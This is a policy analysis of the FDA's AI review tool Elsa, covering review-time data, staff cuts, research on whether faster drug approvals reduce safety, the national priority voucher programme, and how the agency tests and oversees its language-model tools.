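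Faster document review does not help an application that is waiting for inspectors to visit a factory. GAO found that staffing problems had kept the FDA from completing as many drug inspections in 2023 as in earlier years. As of December 2025, the FDA had not fully implemented most of GAO's recommendations.

The schedule of meetings and goal dates also gives reviewers little reason to finish early. A decision counts as on time whether it is made two months before the goal date or on the last day. A reviewer who saves 100 hours on one application will probably spend them on another with a closer deadline.

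The FDA can act early when it chooses to, as it did under the priority voucher programme, which RAPS's *This Week* reports it has now shelved. Reviews outside that programme sometimes finish early too. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives a median approval time of 6.9 months for priority applications in fiscal year 2020. The median then returned to 8.0 months and stayed there through 2025.

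AI could save more calendar time by preventing a second round of review. According to preliminary figures, 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024 won approval in the first round. After a refusal, the sponsor has to fix the faults and then usually wait up to six months for another decision. If Elsa helps a reviewer find a missing analysis in the third month instead of the ninth, the sponsor may be able to supply it before the goal date. Avoiding a refusal would save the sponsor more than half a year, but finding gaps earlier would not help a drug that failed its trial or a factory that failed its inspection.

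### Review times since Elsa's launch

The official figures barely changed between fiscal year 2024, which ended before Elsa existed, and fiscal year 2025, which included its first four months.

| Measure | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| Median approval time, priority | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Median approval time, standard | 11.9 months | 12.0 months |
| New molecular entities and original BLAs decided on time, priority | 38 of 40 | 18 of 18 |
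| The same, standard | 27 of 29 | 4 of 4 |
| Replies to sponsors' answers on clinical holds within 30 days | 91% | 89% |
| Type B meetings, which include pre-IND meetings, scheduled within 60 days | 80% | 83% |

The FDA was missing two of its ten review goals for fiscal year 2025, each by a single late decision. The drop in timely replies on clinical holds is also small enough to be due to chance.

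Trade reporters found much the same for calendar years. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reported that the median for novel drugs approved in 2024 was 11.7 months and rising slowly. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reported that median times in 2025 matched the goals, and *It’s About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reported that the agency met nearly all of its goals for novel products that year.

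Financial analysts were less reassuring. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) reports that the investment bank RBC Capital Markets found the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%. A later RBC analysis of the second half of the year, which included new uses and other changes to drugs already on sale, found that 78% of approvals came on time, compared with 85–90% historically. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) reports the 78% figure alongside an analysis by Jefferies, another investment bank, which found approvals and rejections in line with past years.

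RBC's two results probably use different definitions, because an average of 4% missed deadlines is inconsistent with a historical on-time rate of 85–90%. But both got worse in the months after Elsa's launch, which RBC blamed on short staffing.

None of these changes can be traced to AI. The medians were already at the goal dates before Elsa, so they could hardly have improved unless the agency had started deciding early. Many of the drugs approved in late 2025 had already been under review for months when the agency introduced Elsa. The FDA's online performance data runs to 31 March 2026, too early to show any effect from Elsa 4.0 or HALO.

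There is even less evidence about reviews of trial protocols. The user-fee goals do not cover IND reviews, so the FDA's report to Congress leaves them out. It therefore cannot show whether reviewers now finish earlier within the 30 days or find more problems in that time.

A faster IND review could not save much calendar time. According to HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), sponsors take an average of 380 days from requesting a pre-IND meeting to filing the IND. Ethics review, contracts and other steps can add up to 13 months after that. With average preparation time and the longest later delay, the whole process would take about 805 days, and the FDA's 30-day review is less than 4% of that. AI might save more time by helping staff prepare for the pre-IND meeting, for which sponsors often wait up to 60 days.

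### Fewer people to do the work

The FDA introduced Elsa while it was losing staff unusually fast. In the FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* data, the drug centre shrank from 6,044 employees to 4,951 during fiscal year 2025, and the biologics centre from 1,373 to 1,149. By 31 December 2025 the two centres had 6,010 employees, 19% fewer than 15 months earlier. RAPS's *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop* links the losses to the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, including about 3,500 FDA jobs in layoffs announced in April 2025.

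Of the 1,219 people who left the drug centre that year, 746 left between July and September, just after Elsa's launch. Any comparison of reviews before and after the launch therefore also reflects these departures, which makes Elsa's effect very hard to isolate.

The workload did not fall when staff numbers did. Companies filed 157 original applications in fiscal year 2025, compared with 129 in 2024 and 155 in 2023. Requests for manufacturing changes that need advance approval were 33% above their five-year average.

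Hiring has been slow. The user-fee programme allotted the two centres 44 new positions for fiscal year 2025, and they had filled 17 by the end of that year. In 2026 the agency said it was filling 1,050 jobs, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*, but these include inspectors and criminal investigators as well as reviewers. More than 1,000 jobs were still open in November, when *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) quoted a lawyer who did not expect the shortages to end soon.

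GAO's findings on recruitment, retention and training draw on reports published up to January 2025, so the FDA already had these problems before its largest staff losses. New reviewers also need experienced colleagues to train them, and the FDA now has fewer of those.

The speed-up formula gives a rough test of the official claims. If half the work is gathering information, AI would have to make that half only about 1.6 times faster to offset a 19% loss of staff. If AI made it ten times faster for everyone, the remaining employees could do 47% more work than the full workforce did before (0.81 ÷ 0.55 = 1.47). An agency with that much spare capacity would probably not miss more deadlines or need 1,000 more people.

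This calculation treats all employees as interchangeable, but a faster search does not replace a toxicologist who has left, and many staff may rarely use Elsa. Both points are also reasons to doubt that a large speed-up on one task has produced a large saving across the agency.

### Where the saved time goes

Reviewers could use the time they save to scrutinize applications more closely, for example by rerunning an analysis, reading more case reports or questioning a weak endpoint. Or managers could use it to make up for staff cuts by giving each reviewer more applications. The FDA could say that AI saves time in either case, but only closer scrutiny would make a review more thorough than it was before the cuts.

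Some evidence supports each. Officials describe Elsa as a way to free experts from clerical work, and the analyses that nobody would otherwise have done would count as extra scrutiny. But FedScoop found that the department's 2025 AI inventory included pilots intended to address a staff "shortage". The FDA has fewer people and at least as many applications, so it probably needs most of the saved time to keep up. The balance may differ between a division that lost a third of its staff and one that lost nobody.

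The FDA could find out which is happening from records it has or could easily keep.

| Measure | If the time goes to closer scrutiny | If the time replaces missing reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per application | About the same, with less searching and more analysis | Fewer |
| Applications per reviewer | About the same | More |
| Questions to sponsors | More, and earlier | The same or fewer |
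| Original documents opened | More | The same or fewer |
| Serious faults found only after the review | Fewer | The same or more |

The FDA already has to tell Congress how average staff hours change for each type of application. The average alone can't show whether hours fell because reviewers searched less or because they read less carefully. The FDA would need to record the hours spent on searching, checking and analysis separately. It would also need to adjust for the difficulty of each application, since a new gene therapy may take far more work than a new tablet form of an old drug.

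An experiment would give a clearer answer. When the FDA gave Elsa to every centre at once, it lost the chance to compare divisions that had the tool with divisions that did not. If the agency has not finished connecting HALO, it could still make that comparison by connecting review divisions in random order and measuring the hours spent and faults found in each group.

For marketing applications, the experiment would take more than a year. Suppose the standard deviation of staff hours per application is about half the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving, the FDA would need about 98 applications in each group, which would take 15 months to arrive at the 2025 filing rate. The FDA receives many more protocols and protocol amendments, so a test on those could finish sooner.

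### Federal plans for early trials

On 22 June 2026, HHS (2026) announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical research and bring more of it back to the United States. Much of the plan targets delays outside the FDA's 30-day review, where there is more time to save. For example, sponsors would submit less data before a first trial, and the FDA is considering a rule under which one ethics board would review a trial for all its sites.

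The plan's largest change to protocol review is a pilot for first trials in humans. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shorten the trials' start-up time. University medical centres, hospital networks, contract research companies and regulatory consultants could qualify to help sponsors prepare an IND and assess its toxicology, clinical and manufacturing parts. FDA staff would then review their recommendations and each part of the IND as it arrived, before the formal filing, and the FDA would still make the decision.

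Early review gives a sponsor time to fix a dangerous dosing plan without risking a clinical hold. But under the proposal described in *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026), the outside institutions would both develop protocols and review them. An institution that helped write a protocol may be slow to see its faults, and a company that depends on sponsors for business has a reason to be lenient. An FDA reviewer who starts from a favourable outside recommendation could also miss what it left out, as can happen with an AI summary. The pilot would be safer if the FDA reviewer read the protocol before the recommendation.

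HHS also wants fewer protocol amendments, citing one of its own studies, which found that 45% of amendments were at least somewhat avoidable. The FDA plans to advise sponsors on building flexibility into the first version of a protocol, including how they choose and raise doses. It also plans an online tracker to show when staff have reviewed an amendment and see no need to act. Sponsors often wait for a reply even when the rules let them proceed, so the tracker could save weeks of calendar time without saving any staff hours. It might add staff hours if companies start pressing reviewers to clear amendments quickly.

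Sponsors write protocols as ordinary documents, so software cannot automatically check them. HHS sees an opportunity to invest in standards for protocols that computers can read directly. This part of its plan could help AI most, though it does not depend on a language model. In a machine-readable file, a liver test at week 8 would be a labelled entry instead of a tick in a table that runs over several pages. Ordinary software could then list every liver test without the risk of inventing or missing one. It could not judge whether the tests were frequent enough, but reviewers would have more time for that question.

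PharmaVoice called it an open question whether the reforms would work. The reforms would also change several things at once, which matters for the FDA's separate proposal to test AI in early trials.

The FDA requested comments on that proposal in April 2026 and extended the deadline in a notice the following month (FDA, 2026). *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) is mostly about AI that sponsors would use to recruit patients, choose doses and watch for side effects. It does not propose a test of Elsa, but it includes the FDA's own decision on whether a Phase 1 trial may proceed among the decisions that AI might improve.

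If the pilot succeeds, reviewers may have more to check in each protocol. When software recommends the next dose, reviewers need to know what data it uses, how it handles late test results, and when a doctor can overrule it. Elsa might find the relevant passages quickly, but judging them takes expertise in both medicine and statistics.

The notice includes questions about how to measure speed, safety and the quality of decisions, and what to compare the AI-assisted trials with. The FDA has not publicly answered these questions for Elsa. One measure proposed in the notice is how often AI-supported decisions agree with traditional ones. Agreement is easy to count, but it doesn't show which decision was right when the two differ, and those are the cases where AI could prevent a mistake or cause one.

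In July, RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reported that companies and academics wanted clearer aims and specific metrics. The choice of comparison will matter most. The FDA suggests past trials as one option, but if TrialBlazer shortens start-up times in the same period, the time sponsors save by filing less manufacturing data would look like an effect of AI. Trials that start at the same time without AI would be a fairer comparison.

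## What faster decisions do to drug safety

There appears to be no published study of how AI-assisted review affects the safety of the drugs that reach patients. The closest evidence comes from faster human review. After Congress introduced user fees and review deadlines in 1992, the FDA roughly halved its review times, and researchers have since disagreed about whether drugs became less safe as a result.

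Some studies count postmarket safety events, which are withdrawals, new serious warnings and safety notices that come after approval. The most serious warning a label can carry is a boxed warning, or black-box warning. Other studies count the reports of suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies send to regulators.

### Approvals just before a deadline

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it had approved at other times.

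The FDA immediately objected that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, added that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's group revised its analysis that summer, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reported that the new analysis still found the link.

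Throckmorton's point is serious because, if most approvals come near the deadline, the drugs in the comparison group are unusual. The FDA probably finished reviewing some of them early because they were so urgent. Others probably failed their first round of review and came back with more data, which would make them safer for reasons unrelated to the speed of the decision.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a longer study, first tested whether deadlines change when the FDA decides, using 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, the approval rate among drugs still under review was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its month-six level. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak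 moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

The safety analysis covered 337 of these drugs, all approved from 1993 to 2007. It compared those approved in the two months before the deadline with the rest.

| Event after approval | Odds for approvals just before the deadline, relative to the rest |
|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.27 times |
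| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.54 times (not statistically significant) |

An odds ratio can make a change in risk seem larger than it is. If 10% of the other drugs received a new boxed warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 27% of the hurried drugs did, not 33%. Safety alerts were also significantly more common among the hurried drugs. The model adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition, and the company's experience.

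Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks. Their data from advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut this work short. A drug approved in a hurry might therefore have a poor label even if the drug itself is good.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in the answer, but anyone can check a list of drugs for errors.

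Safety withdrawals are also so rare that a few corrections can change the result. Another study of drugs from roughly the same years found 12 withdrawals among 293 drugs. If the 2012 sample had a similar rate, the ratio of 6.92 was based on about 14 withdrawn drugs, and moving three or four of them between groups could make it much smaller. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but much weaker evidence that bunching makes drugs less safe.

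### Shorter reviews and reported side effects

*The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) examined the length of a drug's review rather than how close the decision was to a deadline. The study covered 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US health research agency that helped to fund the work. In the drugs' first two years on sale, there were 96,751 reports of serious reactions, including 17,797 deaths. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions, 11% more hospitalisations and 11% more deaths. For a drug with the average number of reports, that is about 37 more serious reactions over two years.

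After Olson accounted for review speed, user fees made little difference to drug safety. This is evidence against the theory that industry money made reviewers lenient, and it suggests that any harm came from faster reviews.

Grabowski and Wang reached the opposite conclusion about much the same period in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* They studied 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and adjusted for sales volume, type of drug, patients' age and sex, and whether the drug was already on sale abroad. Shorter reviews were not associated with significantly more serious reactions, hospitalisations or deaths.

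The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In one version of their model, Grabowski and Wang found that a one-year shorter review was associated with 1.2 more death reports per drug per year. That is about 10% of the average of 12, close to Olson's 11% increase for a 10-month shorter review. Grabowski and Wang set this result aside because a few drugs with extreme values may have produced it, and because it disappeared when they measured review time on a logarithmic scale, which they preferred. That choice was defensible, but it means the studies disagree partly about how to treat outliers.

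Grabowski and Wang also found that drugs launched in the United States a year after their first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer serious adverse event reports a year than drugs launched first in the United States. The average was 60. When a drug launches later in the United States, some of its side effects have already been discovered in foreign patients. Faster review means that less of this information is available, even if reviewers read the application carefully.

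### The December surge

Regulators also hurry when no formal deadline requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers thousands of approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of the approvals in the United States and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia.

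They call this "desk-clearing." The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so an official quota would cause a surge in September instead.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The European estimate is statistically strong, while the American one is significant only at the 10% level, although the American result for month-ends is stronger. The gap was wider in years when December had a larger share of approvals. In the United States, a nine-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with about a further 10% more reports per December drug.

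Cohen and colleagues tested two innocent explanations. They found no sign that regulators saved their hardest cases for December, since drugs approved that month had not been under review longer and were no more novel than others. They also found no sign that companies timed weak applications to fall due in December, since drugs due that month did not have more adverse-event reports.

They also estimated the number of lives lost. The United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved at other times draws about 1,200 adverse-event reports. If December drugs draw 20% more, that is roughly 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions took the figure as high as 9,000. The estimate assumes that a less hurried review would have prevented every death in the extra reports.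 Many reported deaths have other causes, and many deaths that drugs do cause are never reported, so the estimate could be far too high or far too low.

Cohen and colleagues suggest capping the number of approvals in any one month, or holding year-end approvals for a second review in January. Either change would slightly delay some good drugs. They also say that hurried approval might still help patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

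### Before and after user fees

A simpler approach is to compare drugs from before and after the 1992 user-fee law. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), by Frank and colleagues, found 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs after the law and 21.2 before it. According to The Hospitalist, the sample was 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009, of which 114 received boxed warnings and 32 left the market for safety reasons. Even if no drug had both, that is under 20 per 100, lower than either published rate, so the published rates presumably adjust for how long each drug had been on sale.

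A before-and-after comparison also reflects other changes over the same period. Companies developed different kinds of drugs, and regulators may have become more willing to issue warnings. More warnings could even be a sign of better monitoring. Withdrawals are a more objective measure, and Grabowski and Wang cite work by Berndt and colleagues, who found that the share of drugs withdrawn was the same before and after 1992.

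Serious safety problems often emerge after a drug is approved. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* reports on a 2017 study by Downing, Ross and colleagues, which covered the 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 (32%) had been withdrawn or had received a boxed warning or a safety announcement. This is a useful baseline, but on its own it doesn't show whether faster decisions affect safety.

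Newer studies focus on accelerated approval, in which the FDA accepts early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, half of them within 2.2 years of approval. This rate is not directly comparable with the 32%, because the cancer study also counted ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market.

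*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, cites several papers that link accelerated approval or shorter approval times to more safety events, and reports consistent results from its own analysis. These findings are a poor guide to how an AI tool that summarises applications would affect safety, because accelerated approval mostly shortens the trials, while the tool would shorten the time reviewers spend reading.

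### Why fast-reviewed drugs look more dangerous

The drugs that the FDA selects for priority review often work in new ways and go to sicker patients. Grabowski and Wang found 57 more reports of serious adverse events a year for a priority drug than for a comparable standard one. A researcher who compared fast reviews with slow ones without accounting for the differences between the drugs would blame speed for risks that came from the drugs themselves.

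The FDA also accepts some of these risks knowingly. It approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin in under five months, with a boxed warning about heart failure on the original label. Patients who later developed heart failure would appear in the database as harms from a quickly reviewed drug, even though reviewers knew of the risk and judged it worth accepting. A review article, *Special FDA designations for drug development*, cites evidence on both the risks and benefits of priority drugs. They were twice as likely as standard drugs to have their labels revised after approval, but their median health gain was 0.175 years of full health per patient, or about 64 days, compared with less than three days for standard drugs.

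Confounding can also hide harm from faster review. If reviewers spend longer on drugs that look dangerous, long reviews will be associated with more harm, and short ones will look safer than they are. In a small sample, a single drug can also badly distort the results. The abortion pill mifepristone took 54 months to review amid political controversy. Each patient takes one pill, so it had an unusually high number of reports per pill sold, which makes slow review look dangerous.

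Another weakness of side-effect reports is that they are voluntary and do not include the number of people who took the drug. Suppose liver damage is reported by 100 of a popular drug's million users and 20 of a rare drug's 10,000 users. The popular drug has five times as many reports but one-twentieth of the risk. Researchers correct for sales, but they cannot fully correct for doctors watching new drugs more closely than old ones.

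None of these studies could randomly assign drugs to fast or slow review, so they make it plausible, but do not establish, that hurried reviewers let more problems through, perhaps 10% to 20% more reported harm. The estimate also comes from a period when an average review took between one and a half and three years. Cutting a review from 12 months to two removes 10 months, as in Olson's example, but that is five-sixths of the review time, a larger proportional cut than any these studies observed.

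### What patients gain, and when speed pays

Judging faster decisions requires counting their benefits as well as their harms. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that faster access under the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It put the loss at no more than about 56,000 life-years, based on drugs submitted in the law's first two periods and later withdrawn for safety. On these estimates, faster access saved at least three times as many life-years as it lost.

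The 56,000 figure is an extreme upper bound only for harm from withdrawn drugs, some of which the FDA would have approved under the old system too. If hurry produces bad labels, as Carpenter and colleagues suspect, much of the harm would come from drugs that stayed on sale at the wrong dose or without a needed warning, which the figure leaves out. The estimated gain depends on how Philipson and colleagues converted an economic estimate into life-years. A large net benefit still seems likely because the old reviews were so long, but further cuts in review time might not bring as much benefit.

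Other researchers have found that drugs can be approved faster without a loss of safety. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a summary by the think tank ITIF of a study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, bases this conclusion on the FDA's attempts to bring drugs to market sooner.

A simple rule shows how the gains and risks trade off. Deciding sooner pays when

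B × Δt > Δp × H

A faster decision does more good than harm if B × Δt is greater than Δp × H. B is the benefit of having the drug for a month, and Δt is the number of months saved. Δp is the added chance that the faster decision approves a harmful drug, and H is the harm such an approval would do. Suppose a drug would save 100 life-years a month and a harmful approval would cause the loss of 20,000. Deciding four months sooner would save 400 life-years, so the added chance of a harmful approval must stay below 400 ÷ 20,000, or 2%.

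| Months saved | Life-years gained | Largest added chance of a harmful approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 400 | 2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative, but whether faster decisions are worthwhile depends heavily on whether the link between deadlines and safety withdrawals is real. If 1% of unhurried approvals ended in a safety withdrawal, odds 6.92 times as high would raise that to about 6.5%. The added 5.5 percentage points (Δp) would outweigh even a 10-month saving. If Schick and colleagues are right that the link is not real, Δp is near zero and almost any saving is worthwhile.

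The rule assumes that the drug works. A faster decision on a useless drug has no benefit and still carries a risk, so an agency setting policy for all applications should average B over all of them, including those it ought to refuse. The rule also treats Δp as a single number, but the risk probably rises with each month removed. Cutting the weeks in which a file sits unread adds no risk, while cutting the weeks in which a physician reads about the deaths may add a lot. Finally, the rule leaves out how H depends on how quickly someone notices the harm after launch.

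It also adds up life-years regardless of whose they are. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may accept a risk that a healthy person with high cholesterol should not. The cholesterol drug may also have good alternatives, which lower B, and millions of users, which raise H. In 2026 the FDA approved one drug for each condition under the same fast-track programme.

### The national priority vouchers

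Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme in June 2025 to speed up reviews. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. A product had to serve one of five priorities, including affordability, domestic manufacturing and large unmet medical needs (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Each voucher covered one product, and companies could not sell their vouchers.

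Companies submitted parts of an application as they finished them and had closer contact with reviewers. A council of senior officials then discussed the review team's recommendation in a meeting modelled on a hospital tumour board, where specialists go over a patient's case together. Formally, the usual legal standard applied and the responsible centre made the final decision.

The FDA had awarded 15 vouchers by early December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 FDA moves reshaping US drug policy*, and 22 by November 2026. By then it had approved 12 of the drugs that received vouchers, five of them after Makary left in May. The approved drugs include a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, and Merck's cholesterol pill Lipfendra. *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill* (Fidler, 2026) calls Lipfendra's July approval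 speedy. Nine drugs remained in the programme, so these counts leave one voucher unaccounted for.

McGovern reports that the programme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs. Reviews normally take 10 to 12 months, so this implies that these took at most two to four, and that the FDA came near its target at least some of the time. But *FDA Shows Caution, Delays Trump-Backed Fast-Track Drugs Over Risks* (Singh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency had delayed several reviews after its scientists raised concerns about safety, efficacy and trial data. The pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib also had a voucher, but its review took about as long as a typical one for a breakthrough cancer drug.

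The delays are somewhat reassuring because they show that reviewers could still slow down when they found a problem, but reviewers may not have had enough time to find the problems. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said in June 2026 that one to two months was too short for a thorough evaluation and almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*.

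PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* reported that George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, had declined to sign approvals under the programme because he doubted its legality. Senior officials were contacting companies to offer vouchers, and staff did not know how to award one to a company that had not applied. Sara Brenner, the deputy commissioner, was next in line to make the final decisions, but officials still disagreed over who had the authority to sign, according to Star Tribune's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track*. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Brenner became acting commissioner in December 2026.

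The choice of drugs caused as much concern as the speed of review. Critics asked whether the FDA was favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. RAPS reported that agency staff had told STAT News the administration was using vouchers as a political tool. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* relays a warning that drug regulation could become a series of one-off deals. Favouritism gives reviewers reason to think their superiors want a particular answer, though it does not necessarily make a drug unsafe.

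On 12 November 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. HHS disputes this and says the pilot continues while the agency considers comments from a public hearing in June. The programme seems to be paused. According to McGovern's account of the Reuters story, the FDA has awarded no vouchers since May, new applications are not advancing, and career scientists again control the timing of the remaining reviews.

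It is too early to know whether the 12 approved drugs are less safe than others. They have been on sale under these approvals for only a short time, and serious warnings often take years to appear. The sample is also very small. If 32% of ordinary drugs have a serious safety event within roughly a decade, about four of these 12 would be likely to have one even if they were just as safe. At least eight would need to have one before chance became an unlikely explanation.

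There appears to be no public record of AI speeding up any of these reviews. Some reviewers may have used Elsa, but descriptions of the programme attribute the speed to early submissions, frequent contact with companies and the attention of senior officials. The safety record of voucher drugs, good or bad, would therefore be weak evidence about AI.

### What carries over to AI

Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the FDA's drug centre in late 2025, objected to the voucher programme's focus on speed. "It should be about efficiency," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026). He wanted the FDA to ask which parts of a review it could do faster, instead of setting a date and expecting staff to meet it.

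Grabowski and Wang drew the same distinction as a graph, with review time along the bottom and the risk of missing a problem up the side. For a given staff and set of tools, the curve slopes downward because more time means less risk. A deadline moves the agency left along the curve, which raises the risk. Better resources lower the whole curve, so the agency can reach the same level of risk in less time. The user-fee law both imposed deadlines and paid for reviewers. The drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. These opposing effects may be why researchers have struggled to find a clear effect on safety.

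AI could lower the curve by giving reviewers the same information in less time, or raise it if reviewers trust summaries that leave things out. Managers could also use a good tool as a reason to set shorter deadlines or leave posts empty, which would move the agency left along the curve again. The FDA has been losing reviewers while introducing Elsa, so this time it lacks the extra staff who cushioned the reforms of the 1990s.

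The December findings suggest that AI might make drugs safer even if the FDA keeps its present deadlines. Harm seemed to rise with the amount of work left at the end of the year. If reviewers use AI to finish routine searches in the spring, they should have less to rush through in December and more time to get the label right in the weeks before a goal date.

AI tools such as Elsa could not supply evidence that does not exist yet, even if they never made a mistake. Reviewers would still lack data on side effects too rare to appear in the trials and, when the United States approves a drug first, data from patients abroad.

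Researchers would need too long to tell from safety events alone whether AI is making the FDA's approvals safer or riskier. Suppose AI raised the share of drugs with a serious event from 32% to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need about 360 drugs reviewed with AI and 360 reviewed without it, and then years of follow-up. The FDA approved only 222 drugs in the decade that Downing and colleagues studied.

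Public approval dates would give an earlier clue. If AI is relieving the workload, approvals should bunch less in December and at month-ends. If the bunching gets worse while staff numbers fall, reviewers are probably still rushing. Either change could have other causes.

Whenever the FDA adds a serious warning to a drug, it could check whether the original application already contained signs of the problem. Reviewers could not have caught a rare reaction that first appeared after a million people had taken the drug, but missing three cases of liver injury in an appendix because the AI summary left them out would be a failure of review and a sign that time had been saved at the expense of scrutiny. To tell, the agency would need a record of what Elsa showed the reviewer and which original documents the reviewer opened. It could run the same check on drugs approved just before Elsa was introduced,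 to see how often reviewers missed such signs without it.

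## Who tests and oversees the FDA's tools

No published figure shows how often Elsa misses a safety test in a protocol. The FDA has its own system for testing language models, and its parent department has a board that governs AI. The White House budget office has written rules for risky government uses of AI, and auditors and Congress can ask questions. So far, these bodies have published mostly plans and appointments.

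### Tests and controls inside the agency

REN Bench, the FDA's automated framework for checking language-model output, is the agency's closest known equivalent to a systematic accuracy test. Turow's conference report seems to be the only public description of it. The agency does not appear to have disclosed what the test datasets contain, which versions of Elsa it has tested, or what score would block a new feature's release to reviewers.

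A framework like this usually contains questions with known answers. Software sends each question to the model and counts how many replies match the stored answers. Because nobody has to mark the replies by hand, the agency can repeat the test whenever the tool changes. Elsa's main model changed in March 2026, and running the same questions through Claude and Gemini would have shown quickly whether the new model missed more. The FDA's confidential files also make good test material, since a model's developer is unlikely to have trained it on the answers.

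The scores depend on the quality of the stored answers. If those answers come from old FDA reviews, they include only what the reviewers noticed, so a model would lose a mark for finding a fault the reviewers had missed and lose nothing for missing it too. Automated marking also makes mistakes, as the test on drug labels showed. Testing the model's output cannot measure how many of its errors reviewers go on to catch.

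Officials at the conference said validating prompts is part of quality assurance, and that both the agency and industry are still learning what makes a good prompt. Prompt validation matters more now that staff can build their own agents, because a central test of Elsa does not cover the instructions one reviewer wrote for one division. The FDA listed "review validation" among the jobs it expected agents to help with. An agent that checks reviews needs its own test, particularly if it runs on the same model as the tool that helped write them.

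Other internal controls protect data. Elsa runs in an environment that meets FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal security standard for unclassified cloud services. This standard and the access controls between centres can keep unauthorized people from seeing a confidential protocol, but they don't affect whether a summary of it is accurate. Turow also warns that staff could use HALO to combine sources that had stayed separate only because the old systems made them hard to combine.

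According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, a privacy assessment of Elsa dates from September 2025. It describes general chat and chat with document libraries, where users choose the material. The FDA announced HALO eight months later, so the assessment covers a tool with much less reach than the current one.

*FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the FDA set up training sessions when it launched Elsa. According to Engadget, Makary said in July 2025 that the training was voluntary, so a reviewer could use the tool without any. The agency has not announced a change since then. When staff criticised Elsa that summer, an HHS spokesperson pointed to its pilot, according to NOTUS. The FDA had not published an error rate from that pilot.

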